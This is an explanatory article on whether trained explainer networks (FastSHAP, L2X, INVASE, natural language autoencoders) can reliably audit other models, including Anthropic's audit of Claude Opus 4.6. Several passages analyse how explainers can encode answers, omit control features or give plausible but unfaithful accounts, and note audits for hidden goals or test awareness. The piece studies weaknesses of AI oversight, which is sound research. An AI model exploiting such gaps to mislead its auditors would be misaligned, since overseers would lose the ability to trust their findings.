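# Can a trained explainer network be trusted to audit another network?

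## What must a trained explainer do to count as an auditor?

A trained explainer is a neural network that learns to explain the behaviour of another neural network. Researchers built the first ones in the late 2010s, largely to save computing time when explaining image and medical classifiers. AI companies now use a newer kind to examine language models before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used one in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Auditing is harder than the early explainers' job because an audit looks for faults that nobody has noticed yet, and people act on its findings.

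### The target and its explainer

A classifier is a function *f* that takes an input *x*, a list of *d* numbers such as pixel brightnesses or laboratory values, and returns a probability for each possible answer, say 0.83 for "fracture" and 0.17 for "no fracture". A language model does the same with text, returning a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The network computes several layers of intermediate numbers between input and output. The list of numbers at one layer and one position is an activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post for general readers, compares activations to neural activity in a brain, which is about as hard to interpret.

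An explainer is a network that produces explanations of a separate network, called the target. Some explainers mark the inputs that mattered for the target's answer. Others take one of the target's activations and describe it in words.

### One pass instead of thousands

The direct way to explain an output is to change the input, run the target again and see how the output changes. Shapley values, which come from game theory, credit each input with the average change in the output when it is revealed to the target, taken over every order in which the inputs could be revealed. An exact calculation needs the target's output for all 2^*d* subsets of *d* inputs, which is more than a billion for 30 inputs. Sampling methods such as KernelSHAP need far fewer, but they have to start again for each new case.

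An amortized explainer does most of that computation once, in training. Each explanation then takes a single pass through one network, according to the definition in the survey *Efficient XAI Techniques* (2023). In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained such a network to output Shapley values. On tables of census, bankruptcy and news data, sampling methods had to run the target between 200 and 2,000 times per case to match the accuracy of one FastSHAP pass. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, FastSHAP explained 1,000 images in 0.04 minutes and KernelSHAP took 454. Training took 694 minutes, so FastSHAP was faster overall for more than roughly 1,500 images. The gap was still large in 2026, when Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues reported in *Learn to Rank* that their explainer took 0.016 seconds to map the important pixels, against 13.6 seconds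 for a method that optimizes each map separately.

An amortized explainer is faster, but it has drawbacks besides the computation needed to train it. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that every new target needs a newly trained explainer, and that the training data must represent the inputs the target receives. The explainer also predicts, from other cases, what a slower method would have found by measuring the target on the case in hand.

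### The scorer decides what the explainer learns

Besides the target network and the explainer, training requires a scorer that assigns a number to each explanation. Training then adjusts the explainer to raise its average score. The score is the only training signal about what makes an explanation good, so if a true explanation and a false one earn the same score, training does not favor the true one.

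In the simplest arrangement, the scorer measures how far the explainer's output is from a slow method's output. *Stochastic Amortization* (2024) shows that noisy estimates can serve as the standard if they are right on average. An explainer trained this way can pick up the slow method's biases.

Schinagl and colleagues use the target itself to score their explainer, which ranks the parts of an image. The explainer scores well if the target's probability for its answer falls quickly as the top-ranked parts are removed, and rises quickly as those parts are added back to a blank image. They point out that an explainer scored pixel by pixel could raise its score by finding fine-grained patterns that exploit weaknesses in the target's architecture. So they score whole regions of a grid, vary the grid's size and position at random, and penalize isolated peaks. These changes affect how the explainer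 is scored, and therefore the maps it learns to draw, without changing the target.

The scorer can also be another network trained alongside the writer. In one such design, a selector picks a few inputs and a predictor guesses the output from those inputs alone. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, warn that the predictor adapts to the selector, so a high score may reflect coordination between the two. Natural language autoencoders, the explainers in Anthropic's audit, have a similar design. A verbalizer turns an activation into text, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that nothing in this objective requires the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. They keep it readable by first training the verbalizer on ordinary summaries and penalizing drift from that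 style, but this does not ensure that the text is true.

### Faithful or merely convincing

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that evaluations often conflate. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. A network trained to imitate human-written explanations will tend to produce plausible ones, but nothing in that training makes them faithful.

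Nor does an explanation's usefulness show that it is accurate. In their invented example, a system highlights random content words when the target is right and random punctuation marks when the target is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents what the target did.

Jacovi and Goldberg want human ratings kept out of tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. They also say a test should not compare explanations with the correct answers, since an explainer must account for the target's mistakes too. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, and give the example of a judge who reads a model's forecast of reoffending and takes the attached reasons to be the real ones. They do not require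 perfect faithfulness, since an explanation is shorter than the process it describes and so loses something. Instead, they propose measuring degrees of faithfulness, down to single cases.

Language models make the confusion easier because their explanations are fluent. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) finds that research on these explanations has put too much weight on how convincing they are. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) worry that a regulator who believes such an autoencoder reveals a model's true thoughts may accept its output as the model's own account, and may take the absence of any reported problem as proof that there is none.

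### Explaining the data and explaining the model

An explanation can also be accurate about the wrong thing. Suppose a hospital uses two X-ray machines equally often, a portable one in the emergency department and a fixed one in the outpatient clinic. Thirty percent of patients scanned on the portable machine have a broken hip, compared with 2 percent on the fixed one. Every break is visible in the image. The hospital trains a classifier to predict broken hips, but the classifier identifies the machine from the look of the image and ignores the bone. It outputs 0.30 for every scan from the portable machine and 0.02 for every scan from the fixed one.

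When a portable scan does show a break, how the Shapley rule divides credit between the bone and the machine depends on the question being asked.

| Question | Credit to the bone | Credit to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs predict the true diagnosis? | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Which inputs change the network's output? | 0 | 0.14 |
| How does knowing an input change the output one would expect? | 0.06 | 0.08 |

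The top row explains the data. The network plays no part in the calculation, so the explanation would be the same for any network, good or bad. It is correct, because a visible break settles the diagnosis, but it would lead an auditor to approve a network that never uses the bones. The middle row explains the model and reveals this fault.

The bottom row concerns the network's output but fills in the missing inputs from the data, and this mixture can mislead. Most broken hips came through the portable machine, so learning that a hip is broken raises the expected output from 0.16 to about 0.28, and the bone gets credit for an effect on the output that it does not have. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found the same problem in real health records in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist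 size. The bottom row's method gave credit to body mass index, which the model never received.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the better method depends on what the explanation is for. When they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, the method that follows the data recovered more of the true genes. For loan applicants who want to know what to change, changes based on the method that follows the model lowered their predicted risk of default much more. They also see some use for the data-following method in checks for bias, because it can show that a lender's model tracks a sensitive trait through correlated inputs. An auditor can use that as a lead, but would still need to find out which inputs the model uses, since those are what someone would have to fix.

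Something close to the hospital example has happened. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 17,587 hip radiographs. From the image alone, the networks identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00 and fractures with an AUC of 0.78. AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers matched test patients with and without fractures on personal traits and hospital variables, including the scanner, the AUC for fractures fell to 0.52. Another group's hip fracture network kept its AUC of 0.99 on a similar test, though that test matched patients on fewer variables. Two networks that make the same diagnosis can thus rely on quite different evidence, and an explanation of the diagnosis cannot show which evidence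 each one used.

The kind of explanation an amortized explainer gives depends on its training. Jethani and colleagues note in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that the same selection method can explain either the population behind the data or a trained model. FastSHAP's default scorer estimates the target's expected output given the visible inputs, which answers the question in the table's bottom row. Even a perfectly trained explainer using this scorer would credit the bone, although FastSHAP also accepts scorers that answer the middle question. The explanation also depends on the explainer's access to the target. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents an explainer that works from a dataset and the target's predictions, without querying the target on new inputs. The paper concedes that an explanation true to the model is "simply unavailable" for such a tool.

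### What an audit demands

A film service can tolerate one wrong explanation in twenty for its recommendations, because customers only want a quick summary and can ignore it. Errors matter more in an audit because the cases it looks for are rare. If ten cases in 10,000 show a dangerous fault, an explainer that is right 99.9 percent of the time may be wrong on exactly those ten. So besides a good average, an auditor needs to make true claims, miss few problems, produce results that hold on unfamiliar cases, and provide a way to check a single explanation.

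Explainers that write prose are known to make false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their verbalizers get details of the target's input wrong. Given a text about a historical dynasty, the explanation might name a king whom the text never mentions. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes in the explanations and confirm what they find by other methods. This is a sensible way to use explanations as hypotheses, but if an audit finding could delay a release, each of its claims must be correct.

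An explainer can make only true claims and still fail by omission. In the hospital, it might correctly mark a metal tag that appears on portable scans but leave out a second cue that also identifies the portable machine. The staff would crop out the tag and think they had fixed the problem. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, describe the danger that readers will conclude that the inputs outside the selection are irrelevant. Omissions are also harder to count than false claims, because counting them requires knowing what the explainer should have found. Researchers avoid this problem by planting a fault in a model and sending an auditor to look for it, but the faults of a model in ordinary use are not known in advance.

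Like any trained network, an explainer can have problems with unfamiliar cases. The proof behind FastSHAP shows that an ideal explainer outputs exact Shapley values for inputs from the training distribution, but it doesn't cover other inputs. Experiments would have to show how much this matters for explainers, but medical classifiers give a sense of the scale. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those systems and 0.815 on images from a third. Even tests on outside data can miss a network's reliance on irrelevant cues, as DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) show in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Schinagl and colleagues offer a partial remedy for explainers, which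 is to train for a few extra steps on the unusual image itself. Three steps raise the time per map from 0.016 to about 0.55 seconds, because the method has to query the target again.

An auditor may also have to rely on a single explanation, which can be wrong. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) gives the example of a restaurant review that a language model classified as negative. A slow, reliable method traced the classification to the words "not amazing", but the amortized explainer marked "Better than" instead. One of the paper's remedies is to train several copies of the explainer from different random starting points and use a slower method for cases where the copies disagree. This catches unstable explanations but is weaker against errors that come from the scorer, because all the copies learned from the same scorer and may make the same mistake.

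A better check could prove the explanation wrong. Šekrst and Geld take their example from earlier work on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered Austin, and the proposed explanation was that it first represented Texas internally. The researchers replaced that representation with one for California, and the model answered Sacramento. If it had still answered Austin, that would have counted against the explanation. Šekrst and Geld object that such checks are missing where audits need them most. If the question is whether a model has a hidden goal or believes it is being tested, there is no independent record to compare with the explanation. The auditor then has little to judge the explanation by except how the explainer learned to write and what its scorer rewarded.

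## How does a network learn to explain by selecting inputs?

A list of the inputs that mattered is a simple kind of explanation, but nobody has correct lists to train an explainer on. The selector-predictor design doesn't need them. The selector picks a few inputs, the predictor guesses the answer from only those inputs, and the selection gets a higher score when the guess is better.

### Rationales for beer reviews

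Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built such a pair for text. They call the selector a generator and the predictor an encoder. The selector receives a whole beer review and gives each word a probability of being kept, and a random draw then keeps or drops the word. The predictor receives only the kept words, which form the rationale, and predicts the reviewer's rating of one aspect of the beer, such as its appearance. A good rationale for a five-star appearance rating would be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

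Training needs only the reviews and their ratings. Each selection has a cost:

cost = (predicted rating − actual rating)² + λ₁ × (words kept) + λ₂ × (switches)

The λ₁ penalty applies to each kept word, which discourages the selector from keeping the entire review. The λ₂ penalty applies to each switch, a point where a kept word sits next to a dropped one, which discourages scattered selections that are hard to read. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁ when they tested the rationales. With that setting, the penalty for keeping three neighboring words in the middle of a review is 3λ₁ + 2λ₂, or 7λ₁. For three separate words, it is 3λ₁ + 6λ₂, or 15λ₁.

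The data came from BeerAdvocate, a website with about 1.5 million reviews. Drinkers who like one aspect of a beer tend to like the others, and the ratings had an average correlation of 63.5 percent, so a network could predict the smell rating from remarks about taste. The researchers therefore chose 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect in which the ratings were less correlated. They tested the rationales on about 1,000 further reviews in which annotators had marked which aspect each sentence describes. Precision is the percentage of selected words that fall in sentences about the right aspect.

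| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector, each choice depends on earlier ones | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
| Selector, independent choices | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Attention model (weights every word) | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Linear classifier on words and word pairs | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |

All four methods selected 13 or 14 percent of the words for appearance and 7 percent for the other two aspects. The selector finds the right part of the review, but precision doesn't show which words in a sentence affected the predicted rating. The result also depends on how the researchers prepared the data. In ordinary reviews, praise for the taste is evidence about the smell rating, so a faithful rationale might include it and have lower precision.

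They also tried the method on questions from the AskUbuntu help forum, where the task was to find similar questions. Mean average precision, which is higher when true matches rank near the top, was 53.0 out of 100 when searching with the full body of a question, 54.6 with a rationale of about 12 percent of the words, and 60.0 with the human-written title. The rationale thus kept the words that were useful for the search and dropped some of the noise.

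This design has no separate target network. The predictor's rating is the system's rating, so the pair explains its own prediction. That is attractive for someone building a new system, because the predictor never receives the values of the dropped words. It is less useful to an auditor examining an existing network, because a new pair could reach the same ratings from different evidence, just as two hip fracture networks can make the same diagnosis for different reasons.

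### Explaining a network that already exists

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) adapted the design to this case with a method called L2X. L2X leaves the target network unchanged and trains the selector and predictor on the target's outputs. If the target gives a bad review a 0.83 probability of being positive, the predictor has to reproduce 0.83. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) calls this the post-hoc setting because the labels come from an already trained classifier.

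L2X looks for the selection with the highest mutual information with the target's answer. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For the selected inputs X_S and the target's answer Y, it is

I(X_S; Y) = E[ log ( P(X_S, Y) / (P(X_S) P(Y)) ) ]

where E is an average over cases. Suppose a target calls half of all film reviews positive, so that its answer carries one bit of uncertainty. Words that always settle the answer have one bit of mutual information with it. Words that always leave the answer 90 percent certain have 0.53 bits, and words that leave it at 50 percent have none.

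The joint probability P(X_S, Y) equals P(X_S) times P(Y | X_S), so the formula simplifies to

I(X_S; Y) = E[ log P(Y | X_S) ] − E[ log P(Y) ]

The last term depends only on how often the target gives each answer overall, so the selection can't change it. The selector should therefore make the first term as large as possible by choosing inputs from which the target's answer is easy to guess.

The difficulty is P(Y | X_S). It is the target's average output over everything the hidden inputs could have been, given the visible ones. If the only visible word is "dull", computing it would mean averaging the target's output over all possible reviews with "dull" in that position. L2X replaces this unknown probability with a guess, Q(Y | X_S). Whatever the guess,

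E[ log P(Y | X_S) ] ≥ E[ log Q(Y | X_S) ]

The gap between the two sides is the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals P. The right-hand side, called a variational lower bound, can be estimated from examples, unlike the left-hand side. Training raises this bound by improving the guess and by selecting more informative inputs.

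L2X therefore needs a second network, the predictor, to supply Q. In principle each possible selection needs its own Q, but there are more than 10^19 ways to choose 10 words from 400, so Chen, Song and colleagues use one network for all of them and replace the hidden inputs with zeros. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that the information-theoretic interpretation holds only if the predictor has learned the right conditional probabilities. With a poor predictor, a selection can score well because it suits that predictor.

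Even with a perfect predictor, L2X can mislead an audit by selecting features that the classifier doesn't use. Suppose every scan from the hospital's portable X-ray machine shows a metal tag, but the classifier recognizes the machine by the grain of the image. The tag and the grain are then equally informative about the classifier's output, so the L2X objective doesn't favor the grain over the tag.

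### Learning from a yes-or-no choice

Training computes the gradient, which is how much the score would change if each of a neural network's weights changed slightly, and moves the weights in the direction that improves the score. This procedure breaks when the selector must either keep or drop a word. A slight change in the selector's weights usually leaves the choice the same, so the score doesn't change until the choice flips.

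L2X gets around this with a soft version of the choice, called the Concrete relaxation or Gumbel-softmax trick. The selector gives each word a log-probability, and L2X adds random noise to it. It then divides the sums by a number called the temperature and converts them to positive weights that add up to 1. Say the sums for three words are 0.2, −0.1 and −0.5. At a temperature of 1, the weights are 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22. At 0.1, the temperature in the L2X experiments, they are 0.95, 0.05 and 0.001, which is close to picking only the first word. But the weights still change smoothly with the selector's output, so the gradient can pass from the predictor back to the selector.

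To select several words, L2X draws *k* such sets of weights, keeps the largest weight each word received, and multiplies the word's numerical representation by it. After training, it drops the noise and returns the *k* words with the highest scores. The user chooses *k*, which is the same for every case. With *k* set to 10, L2X highlights ten words whether the prediction for a review depends on one word or fifteen.

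Chen, Song and colleagues tested L2X on a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90 percent accuracy. L2X selected ten words per review, from an average of 231, and the researchers ran the target network on those words with everything else set to zero. The network gave its original answer for over 90 percent of the test reviews. When L2X selected one sentence per review for a different target network, the figure was about 85 percent. For a network that told handwritten 3s from 8s, four of 49 image patches were enough to reproduce the original answer in 95.8 percent of cases.

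They call this measure post-hoc accuracy. Its advantage is that it tests the selections on the target, which never trained with the selector. But, as Jethani and colleagues note, the target learned from complete inputs, so its behavior on nearly blank ones may mean little.

The researchers also asked people recruited online to judge the sentiment from the ten words. Their judgments matched the target's answer for 84.4 percent of reviews, against 83.3 percent for people who read the full text. The calculation left out reviews that people judged neutral from the ten words. This is good evidence that the words convey an opinion to a reader, but weaker evidence that the target relied on them, since a network could reach the same answer from a director's name.

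### Letting the number of inputs vary

*INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) removed the fixed *k*. Its selector assigns each input a probability, then independently keeps each one with that probability. A penalty λ for every kept input discourages the selector from keeping many, so it can keep two inputs in an easy case and eight in a hard one.

A 2021 walk-through of the method, also titled *INVASE*, defines the loss as the KL divergence between the prediction from all the inputs and the prediction from the selected inputs, plus the size penalty. This goal is nearly the same as L2X's. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) shows that one part of the divergence doesn't depend on the selection, so minimizing the divergence means maximizing the expected log-probability of the answer given the selected inputs, as L2X does. But the answer in the INVASE loss is the label recorded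 in the data, so the method explains the data unless the user substitutes a target network's outputs.

INVASE keeps its coin flips as they are, so no gradient can pass through them. Instead it uses a score-function gradient, which Lei and colleagues had used before. The method draws a selection *s* at random, computes its reward *R*, and uses the identity

gradient of E[*R*] = E[ *R* × gradient of log π(*s* | *x*) ]

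where π(*s* | *x*) is the probability that the selector makes selection *s* for input *x*. In effect, training tries out selections and makes those with higher rewards more likely. It never needs to know how the reward would respond to a slightly different selection.

These estimates are noisy. Some reviews are hard to classify even from the full text, so every selection from them earns a low reward, and training would make the selector less likely to choose whichever words were randomly kept. INVASE therefore trains a third network, the baseline, to predict the answer from all the inputs, and subtracts the baseline's log-probability from the predictor's. This removes much of the effect of a hard review. Jethani and colleagues note that the subtraction doesn't change the objective for the selector and predictor, because the baseline's output doesn't depend on the selection.

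### One objective and one training step

Jethani and colleagues write the common objective of L2X and INVASE in a single line. Training maximizes

E[ log q(*y* | m(*x*, *s*)) − λ R(*s*) ]

The average is over the training cases and the selections the selector draws for each. The function m hides the inputs that *s* leaves out, q is the probability the predictor gives to the answer *y*, and R(*s*) measures the size of the selection. The beer-review model has the same form but uses squared error instead of the log-probability.

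| | Lei and colleagues | L2X | INVASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the predictor must match | Reviewers' ratings | The target's outputs | Labels in the data |
| Limit on the selection | Penalties on length and switches | Fixed number *k* | Penalty on length |
| How the selector learns | Rewards for random selections | Gradient through soft choices | Rewards for random selections, minus a baseline |

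Suppose a target network classifies the sentence "The acting was dull" as negative, and an INVASE-style explainer is trained on the target's answers. At the start, the selector gives each of the four words a 0.5 probability of being selected. The penalty is 0.1 per selected word. The baseline, which reads the whole sentence, gives "negative" a probability of 0.9.

The first random draw keeps "acting" and "dull", and the predictor gives "negative" a probability of 0.8. The reward is log 0.8 − log 0.9 − 0.2, or about −0.32. The next draw keeps "The" and "was". The predictor now gives "negative" a probability of 0.5, which is no better than chance, and the reward falls to about −0.79.

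Both rewards are negative, so on its own, each draw would make its selection less likely. The second draw has the larger effect, so the two don't cancel when averaged. With a step size of 1, the probabilities of "acting" and "dull" rise from 0.50 to about 0.53, and those of "The" and "was" fall to about 0.47.

"Acting" has gained only because it was drawn with "dull". Later draws can correct this. If "dull" alone gives "negative" a probability of 0.79, its reward is about −0.23, which is higher than −0.32 because dropping "acting" reduces the penalty more than it reduces accuracy. Over many draws and many reviews, the selector learns to keep "dull" and drop the rest.

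The predictor learns in the same step. It raises its probability of "negative" for both masked sentences, including the one that shows only "The" and "was". If the selector began keeping those two words mainly in negative reviews, the predictor could learn to infer "negative" from the selector's choice of words.

The soft and hard approaches differ in accuracy and speed. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) repeated the beer-review experiment with choices that let gradients through, and its predictor made smaller errors than one trained with coin flips. Ellinson and colleagues timed both approaches on 10,000 training cases and 10,000 explanations. L2X took three seconds and INVASE took one hour and 19 minutes.

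### Tests with known answers

On artificial data, researchers write the rule that generates the answers, so they know which inputs are relevant. Chen, Song and colleagues used four such rules with ten inputs each. They trained a target network on each dataset, gave L2X the number of relevant inputs, and checked how highly it ranked those inputs. L2X did better than five other methods, including KernelSHAP, on two of the datasets, and tied for best on a third. On the fourth, all the methods came close to a perfect ranking.

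This test assumes that the target learned to use the relevant inputs and ignore the others. Chen, Song and colleagues considered the assumption safe because the target's error rate was low. It is reasonable for a simple artificial rule, but an auditor has to find out whether it is true.

Yoon and colleagues reported that INVASE significantly outperformed the best existing methods on artificial and real data. On the artificial data, they measured the share of relevant inputs that the selector found and the share of its selections that were irrelevant. In 2026, Ellinson and colleagues reran both methods on six rules of this kind. INVASE found 83 to 100 percent of the relevant inputs, and at most 9 percent of its selections were irrelevant. L2X found 30 to 75 percent of the relevant inputs, even though it was again told how many to look for.

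That gap may be due as much to how the researchers trained L2X as to the method itself. Jethani and colleagues had earlier tested both explainers on three of the same rules, also with 10,000 training cases. Their L2X found 79 to 81 percent of the relevant inputs, compared with 44 to 53 percent in the later test. INVASE changed much less, finding 80 to 86 percent in the earlier test and 83 to 90 percent in the later one. An auditor therefore can't assume that a newly trained explainer will match a published recovery rate.

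## How can a selection carry the answer instead of the evidence?

MNIST is a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Jethani and colleagues trained L2X on it with a selector that keeps one pixel per image. The predictor identified the right digit from that pixel in 96.0 percent of the test images, compared with 97.8 percent for a network that received all 784 pixels.

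The position of a single pixel can identify which of ten digits an image shows, even though its brightness can't. Choosing one of 784 pixels can convey log₂ 784, or about 9.6 bits, and naming one of ten digits takes only log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The selector receives the whole image, so it can recognize a 3 and then keep a pixel from an area it uses only for 3s. The predictor learns which area goes with which digit. Together they classify the image correctly, but a person looking at the explanation sees a dot unrelated to the shape of a 3. Researchers call this encoding because the choice of pixel is a code for the answer.

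The one-pixel explanations resulted from how the researchers chose the pixel limit. They tried limits from 1 to 200 and kept the smallest whose accuracy came within 5 percent of the full network's. That rule would be sensible if accuracy measured the quality of the evidence.

### Why training favors a code

Jethani and colleagues proved that the objective behind L2X and INVASE rewards this result. Their Lemma 1 assumes that the inputs together fully determine the answer, that there are no more possible answers than inputs, and that each extra selected input raises the penalty. Under these conditions, the best-scoring selector selects at most one input per case, however many inputs the answer depends on.

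The proof uses the fact that *D* inputs give *D* ways to show exactly one. If there are at most *D* possible answers, the selector can assign each answer its own input. It works out the answer from the full data and shows the matching input, and the predictor looks up which answer that input stands for. The predictor is then right every time, so no other selector can lead to higher accuracy. A selector that shows two or more inputs incurs a larger penalty, so its total score is lower.

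The selector can also encode an uncertain answer in its choice, such as an 83 percent chance of a fracture. For a yes-or-no question, giving the probability in whole percentage points takes 101 signals, and choosing one pixel out of 784 provides 784. If the selector may show zero, one or two pixels, it has 1 + 784 + 306,936 = 307,721 signals.

An audit can easily meet the conditions of Lemma 1. A classifier is a fixed function, so its input determines its top answer, and a photograph or film review has far more pixels or words than the classifier has possible answers.

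A selection can carry the answer without any intent to hide something, because the training objective has no term for whether the visible values support the answer. Ellinson and colleagues call the usual training loss an "ill-posed proxy" for the one that researchers intend. The intended loss depends on how well the selected values predict the answer. In practice, the predictor receives a full-length input with some entries blanked out, so the input also reveals which entries the selector chose.

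Lemma 1 describes the best possible score, and actual training may fall short of it. On MNIST, INVASE kept much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attributed to poor optimization. Another jointly trained explainer, which they built for comparison, marked 1s and 7s with only a few pixels or none.

They also trained explainers on chest X-rays labeled normal or cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). Doctors can diagnose cardiomegaly by comparing the widths of the heart and chest, so a good explanation should mark the edges of both. L2X selected ten patches per image and reached 75.0 percent accuracy, against 78.0 percent for a network with the full image, but its selections missed many important pixels. *Can We Learn to Explain Chest X-Rays?* stresses that encoding appears even in a medical imaging task this simple.

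### Inputs that decide which other inputs matter

Some inputs matter because they determine which other inputs are relevant. Jethani and colleagues call them control-flow features and give the example of troponin, a blood test for heart injury. In a patient with chest pain, an abnormal result suggests a heart problem, so a heart scan better predicts the risk of death. A normal result suggests another cause, so a chest X-ray may be more informative. A model that predicts deaths this way uses troponin for every patient.

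A jointly trained explainer would leave troponin out. It would show the heart scan for some patients and the chest X-ray for others, and the predictor could infer the troponin result from which image it received. If the model misread troponin values, an auditor would find no mention of troponin in the explanations.

Lemma 2 generalizes the example to answers that come from a decision tree in which each branch ends in a different set of inputs. One selector could show the inputs at the end of the branch along with the control-flow features that led there. Another could show only the inputs at the end. The predictor does equally well with either selection, because the final inputs alone identify the branch. With one control-flow feature and a penalty of 0.1 per input, leaving the feature out raises the score by 0.1.

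Jethani and colleagues tested this on three artificial datasets in which the sign of one input decides which of the others determine the answer, so that input is always relevant. L2X selected it in 24 to 62 percent of cases and INVASE in 38 to 47 percent. If fully optimized, neither method would select it at all. The researchers attribute INVASE's selections of it to incomplete training, and L2X's to the requirement that it select a fixed number of inputs, which left room for this one.

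Ellinson and colleagues call such inputs switch features and found another way a selector can hide them. Suppose a café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate when the temperature is below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea when it is warmer. The selector can show the temperature on cold days and hide it on warm ones. The predictor then learns to treat a blank temperature as "warm" and loses no accuracy. If 80 percent of days are warm, the temperature can be missing from at least 80 percent of the explanations.

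In the researchers' own artificial data, the switch, which is the input that controls the others, divides the cases evenly, so an explainer can omit it at least half the time without penalty. INVASE included it in about 51 percent of cases and L2X in about 58 percent. On the three datasets with a switch, INVASE found 83 to 90 percent of the relevant inputs, and nearly all of those it missed were switches. When the researchers added the missing switches by hand, the figure rose to at least 99.8 percent.

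### A definition of encoding

An explanation made by selection consists of the choice of inputs and their values. A reader given the explanation "not amazing" pays attention to the words and gives little thought to why the explainer picked them over others. Puli and colleagues define encoding as information about the answer that the choice provides beyond what the values provide.

In one example, three random bits, *a*, *b* and *c*, are each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The answer equals *a* 90 percent of the time when *c* is 1, and *b* 90 percent of the time when *c* is 0. The explainer shows *a* when *c* is 1 and *b* when *c* is 0, but never shows *c*.

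Suppose the explanation is "*a* = 1". Someone who knows only that value doesn't know *c*. Half the time *c* is 1, and the answer is then 1 with probability 0.9. The other half of the time the answer follows *b*, which could be either 0 or 1, so the probability is 0.5. Altogether,

P(answer = 1 | *a* = 1) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

But the explainer shows *a* only when *c* is 1, and someone who knows this can be more confident:

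P(answer = 1 | *a* = 1, explainer chose *a*) = 0.9

The value of *a* justifies 70 percent confidence, and the other 20 points come from the explainer's choice.

Formally, let *v* be a selection, x_v the values of the inputs in it, and E_v a variable that is 1 when the explainer chooses *v* and 0 otherwise. An explainer encodes if, for some set of explanations that it produces with nonzero probability, the answer still depends on E_v once x_v is known. In the example, when *a* = 1, the answer is 1 with probability 0.9 if the explainer chose *a* and 0.5 if it didn't.

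A selection can carry the answer only if the visible values leave some doubt about whether the explainer would make that selection, and the selection provides information about the answer. An explainer that always shows the same inputs therefore can't encode, and neither can one that chooses between *a* and *b* by tossing a coin. When an explainer doesn't encode, the visible values alone predict the answer as well as the whole explanation does. Puli and colleagues call this property "what you see is what you get".

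The three bits also illustrate what joint training rewards. The table applies the L2X and INVASE objective with a penalty of 0.05 per visible input. Scores closer to zero are better.

| What the selector shows | Inputs shown | Predictor's confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always *a* | 1 | 70% | −0.66 |
| *c*, and whichever of *a* and *b* the answer follows | 2 | 90% | −0.43 |
| Whichever of *a* and *b* the answer follows | 1 | 90% | −0.38 |
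| Nothing if the answer is probably 1, *a* if it is probably 0 | 0.5 on average | 90% | −0.35 |

Only the explanation that includes *c* fully accounts for where the answer comes from, and it scores lower than both codes.

Encoding can also confuse a reader. Without noise, the answer in the example always equals *a* or *b*. Suppose *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. If *c* is 0, the explainer shows *b* and the answer is 1. If *c* is 1, the explainer shows *a* and the answer is 0. A reader who compares these two cases finds the same values of *a* and *b* but different explanations and answers, with nothing visible to account for the change.

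### Codes that look like evidence

Puli and colleagues show that their definition covers three types of encoding from earlier work. In one of these, position-based encoding, the values of the selected features can be irrelevant. In their example, an explainer for a model that distinguishes pneumonia from a cold shows the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair color when it isn't. The one-pixel digits work the same way. A careful reader has a good chance of noticing this type, because height is clearly not a reason to diagnose pneumonia.

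Prediction-based encoding is harder to notice. The explainer works out the answer from the full input, then shows the part of the input that most strongly predicts that answer on its own. Take the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." The opinion of the film is "not great", but in most reviews "terrible" is a stronger sign of a negative opinion, so the explainer shows "terrible", a word about the reviewer's day. Puli and colleagues credit this type to *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023), in which a simple method of encoding the label inflated scores on a test meant to detect encoding.

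Marginal encoding hides a control-flow feature, as in the troponin and three-bit examples. It is probably the most convincing type, because everything in the explanation is relevant. The heart scan does help predict the patient's risk, and a doctor who checked it would find nothing wrong. But the doctor can't learn from the explanation why the model relied on the scan for this patient and on an X-ray for the next.

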